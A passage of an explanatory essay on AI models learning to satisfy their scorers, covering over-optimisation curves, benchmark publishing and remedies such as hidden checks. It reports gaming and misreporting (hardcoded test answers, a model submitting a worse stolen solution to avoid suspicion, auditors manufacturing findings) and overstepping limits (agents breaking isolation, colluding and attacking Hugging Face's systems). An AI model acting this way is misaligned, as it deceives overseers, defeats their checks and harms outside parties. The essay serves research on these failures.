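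M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but blames universities as well. They have long judged mathematicians by the number of papers they publish, and he finds it strange to build such a system and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing what it rewards. On this view, paper counts had started to fail as a proxy for understanding before AI arrived. He also thinks it naïve to expect commercial companies to share mathematicians' aims.

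OpenAI uses a solved problem as a proxy for its model's ability, and the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence of that ability. For the medallists, a solved problem used to be evidence that people had learned something, but the proof can demonstrate what the model can do without showing that people understand more. The declaration is therefore a good reason to reconsider how companies release their results, but not a reason to doubt the model's ability.

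### Whether to publish a good benchmark

Publishing a test to warn people about AI progress may bring forward the abilities it was meant to track, because a good test makes it easier to compare and improve new models. The history of shared tests makes this plausible. If Donoho is right that shared data and a clear score speed up research, they will do so whether or not the test's designers want faster progress.

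How much a test accelerates progress probably depends on its form. A public set of programming tasks with an automatic checker is also a training environment, because a developer can run a model on it millions of times and reward the successes. The Remote Labor Index is much harder to use for training, since somebody has to compare each finished project with a professional's work, though a company can still use it to set priorities.

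The case for publishing benchmarks is that large companies will measure their models anyway. They already have private tests and buy specialised training tasks, so another public benchmark may not help them much, but it tells everyone else much more. Without the Remote Labor Index, an employer who saw only Astra's scores of 98% and 100% on technical tests could easily have overestimated how much freelance work it was ready to do. A government that looked only at the 2.5% result from 2025 would have had no measure of how quickly that was changing.

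Designers can try to get both benefits by publishing the method and the scores but keeping the tasks private. Private tasks are harder to train on directly, although Akhtar and colleagues couldn't show that keeping them private delays saturation. Nobody has measured how much sooner an ability arrives because of a single benchmark, so the size of the risk is a guess. For tests of ordinary work that people have to grade, the risk is probably small enough to justify publishing the tasks. For an automatically checked test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, the same reasoning supports releasing the scores but withholding the tasks.

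## Models that learn to satisfy their scorer, 2022 to 2026

An automatic check lets developers train a model on millions of tasks, but it rewards any answer that passes, including answers its designers would reject if they read them. Since 2022, researchers have measured how far developers can push a score before the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall. They have also found that some models infer what the scorer rewards and tailor their answers to it.

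### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring Goodhart's law in a language model requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and paying people to judge them all is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, optimised a language model's answers against one of these proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

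In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this selection moves the answers away from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If every answer became ten times as likely as before, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

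With d as the square root of this number, and the original model's average score set to 0, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
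|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer who looked only at the proxy score would see it improve all the way down the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Their other method was reinforcement learning, for which the best formula was

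gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

A logarithm grows slowly, so this curve peaks later, at d = 20 instead of 2 with the same α and β. But reinforcement learning also changes a model in ways that affect neither score, so it covers more distance for the same improvement, and the later peak doesn't make it ten times safer. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were similar.

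Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The curves have held up fairly well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, one of the best-known shortcuts, did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

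Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of data limits the gain. They treated the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 ln N) above average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this ceiling.

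More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Leaving aside p and the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the ceiling by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues checked this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

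Both studies use a model as the judge, so neither captures the mistakes that human judges make. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Cheating on coding and agent tasks

Programming has this trouble too, even though a computer can run the code, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a developer asks for a function that adds a journey time to a departure time, and one test checks that 14:40 plus 95 minutes gives 16:15. A function that recognises those two inputs and returns a stored answer passes the test without doing the addition.

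Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding among the things that current models routinely do to score well, along with training systems on the test set and playing down problems in their own work.

How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. On tests designed to expose the behaviour, these models reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and took a final action aimed at satisfying it in 39% to 42%. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

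These figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the tests deliberately put the grader's preferences in conflict with the user's. They show that a developer who only reads a model's reasoning will miss some cases, since the models acted to satisfy the grader more often than they mentioned doing so.

Models can also hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

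Aouad and colleagues recount a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that shows how hard it is for developers to prevent all this by writing a better score. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if improving it can never make performance on the true goal worse. They found that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true goal. A set of software tests almost never does this. But the result concerns only whether hacks are possible, and a hackable score can still be useful if training rarely finds them.

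### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Companies that focus on coding hope the skills will carry over to other work. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

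Their own experiments fit this. They took OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it trained to cheat on tests, then changed what each model had learned about its grader's preferences. The ordinary model's behaviour shifted towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86. Learning to cheat had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general. Because the model was deliberately trained to cheat, the experiment is better evidence of what cheating leads to than of how often it arises.

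One attempted remedy, inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction during training that permits the cheating or even asks for it. The model still earns its reward by cheating, but because the instruction allows this, the training gives it less practice at defying the developer. Højmark and colleagues report that the method helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. It also doesn't make the score more accurate, since a model that cheats with permission still hasn't solved the problem.

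### Siding with the grader

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and a model whose goal is to do what the developer intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The CoinRun agent's goal was ambiguous in the same way, and researchers resolved the ambiguity by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues did something similar by changing the text the model had been given about its grader.

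Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used training to convey the grader's preference because a capable model may take a statement of it in the prompt for a test and respond to the test.

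| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model broke its promise in nearly nine out of ten cases when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, close to its rate before it read any documents. It nearly always kept its promise when they said the grader wanted honesty, so an evaluator who saw only that result would have called the model honest.

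Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users and other authorities, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible.

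All of this comes from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the ones OpenAI released. One attempt to replicate the finding also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of that training, or the wrong kind, for the tendency to develop, or the o3 result may be specific to how OpenAI trained o3. One student's replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning on checked answers always produces reward-seeking.

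In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would earn high scores in training. It considers it far from certain that any of them will take hold, partly because of techniques such as inoculation prompting.

### Why varied training might make it worse

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

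change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and success / average success

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The average success rate is 51% and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.009, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.009 / 0.51, or 1.8 percentage points, in one round. If the advantage stayed the same, 20 such rounds would take the trait from 10% of answers to about 81%. In the paper's small simulation, a trait correlated with success spread even though the reward did not measure it. A trait that never appeared in an answer could not spread, however useful it would have been.

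Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a more general account of these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many kinds of task.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 problems. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind gets 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick gets only 100 chances, but a strategy that works on every kind still gets 10,000. Working out what the grader rewards is such a strategy, because every task has a grader. The essay *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis from a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training was varied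 enough.

This prediction complicates the advice to replace one target with many. People who recommend mixed training hope that variety will force the model to learn general methods. If the prediction is right, it will, but some of those methods may be unwelcome. Learning to satisfy the scorer raises the score in every subject, as do checking one's own work and careful arithmetic, so a developer can't tell from the score which of these has grown.

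The argument assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward than simply doing the task, and that it transfers between tasks better than honest problem-solving does. Either assumption may be false. The first is doubtful where the check is exact and can't be gamed, as with the final answer to an arithmetic problem. The o3 results don't test either assumption because they follow one run over time and don't compare varied training with narrow training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with equal compute, one on a single subject and one on many, and apply the contrasting documents to both.

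The prediction does not make a single target safe either. The model in Anthropic's study learned to cheat only on coding tasks, yet its behaviour also worsened elsewhere. Variety can also expose ordinary shortcuts. If CoinRun's designers had put the coin in a different place on each level, running to the end of the level would no longer have reliably earned the reward. But variety helps only if the shortcut fails to achieve the goal on some training task, and as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on every task the developer adds.

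### Agents against a benchmark's scorer

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents went much further to satisfy a scorer. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and organised joint projects to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

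In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation group METR and for Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could not pass honestly. The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

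This happened during testing rather than training, so the agents' successes and failures did not change the models. Their tendency to act this way came from earlier training or from their situation. The investigation did not cover incidents during training, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Still, it is hard to think of a clearer example of agents pursuing a score at the expense of a task's purpose. The behaviour is also an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

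Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers and thought the shared research into cheating would be widely useful. Perhaps the agents had come to share the goal of defeating the scorer. Their stated reasons may also be incomplete.

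Only a small minority of the launched agents communicated, and the investigators had just six days on site. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

### Remedies

#### Hidden checks

Developers can hold back some tests and check whether a model that passes the visible ones also passes the hidden ones. This would catch the program that stores the answer 16:15, because it would fail on any other journey. Stalled scores on benchmarks outside the training were a similar warning sign in the SPIRAL experiments.

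If the hidden checks also affect the reward, they have to catch a large share of the cheating. Suppose a shortcut always passes the visible tests, and a hidden check catches it with probability q and cuts the reward from 1 to 0. The shortcut then earns 1 − q on average. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the check has to catch more than 70% of shortcuts before honest attempts earn more on average. On an impossible task, honest attempts earn nothing, so shortcuts earn more unless the check catches every one.

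Deducting a point for each shortcut caught lowers the shortcut's average reward to 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction caught. Catching just over half then makes cheating a losing strategy, even on an impossible task. But the penalty also strengthens the incentive to avoid detection, and the Mythos case shows that a model can already disguise a stolen answer. Developers can reduce this pressure by using some checks only for monitoring, not training. Even those checks slowly become targets if developers keep choosing the version of the model that does best on them.

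Impossible tasks make good hidden checks because any pass is a sign of cheating or a broken scorer. They belong in a well-isolated test rather than in training, where an undetected pass would reward the cheating they are supposed to reveal.

#### Early stopping

The over-optimisation curves are a reason to stop optimising before the gold score starts to fall. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from that starting point, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

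To know when to stop, a developer needs some measure of true quality, or at least a good estimate of the curve. As a rough rule, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a thousand times as much data justifies only modestly more optimisation.

Early stopping is a less attractive remedy for reward-seeking. During the training meant to improve its abilities, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, so stopping sooner would probably have sacrificed some of those abilities.

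#### Better graders

Larger reward models trained on more data can withstand more optimisation, and developers can also retrain them on the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise it from about 5 to about 12. They had not tested this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Each round also requires new human judgements.

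Changing the question a grader answers can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how worrying its findings were, then for reaching the right verdict on models with planted behaviours. It learned to cheat on both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established.

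A judge that compared two investigations of the same model proved harder to fool. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, because training only on models with something to find gives an auditor no reason to clear any of them. When models with nothing to find made up half of the training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. Comparing investigations may have its own weaknesses that longer training would expose.

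#### Several independent measures

Using several scorers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, ability and error each have a variance of 1, so a score of 3 indicates an ability of 1.5. Averaging four scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25, and an average score of 3 then indicates an ability of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. If the scorers share half of their error variance, perhaps because they all give long answers higher scores, the same average indicates an ability of only 1.85, and adding more scorers with the same shared error cannot raise this above 2.

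Gao and colleagues noted that reward models are substantially correlated, so four copies trained on similar data may add little. Tests of the finished code, human review and a record of how often the code fails in use are more likely to go wrong in different ways. Developers can also use the lowest score instead of the average, so that an answer has to satisfy every scorer. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which similar ensembles or cautious scoring methods reduced over-optimisation.

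A model that tries to work out what each scorer rewards can learn to satisfy all of them, even when the measures are varied. At least one measure then has to test why the model behaves well, for instance by changing what the model has learned about its graders and checking whether the good behaviour continues.
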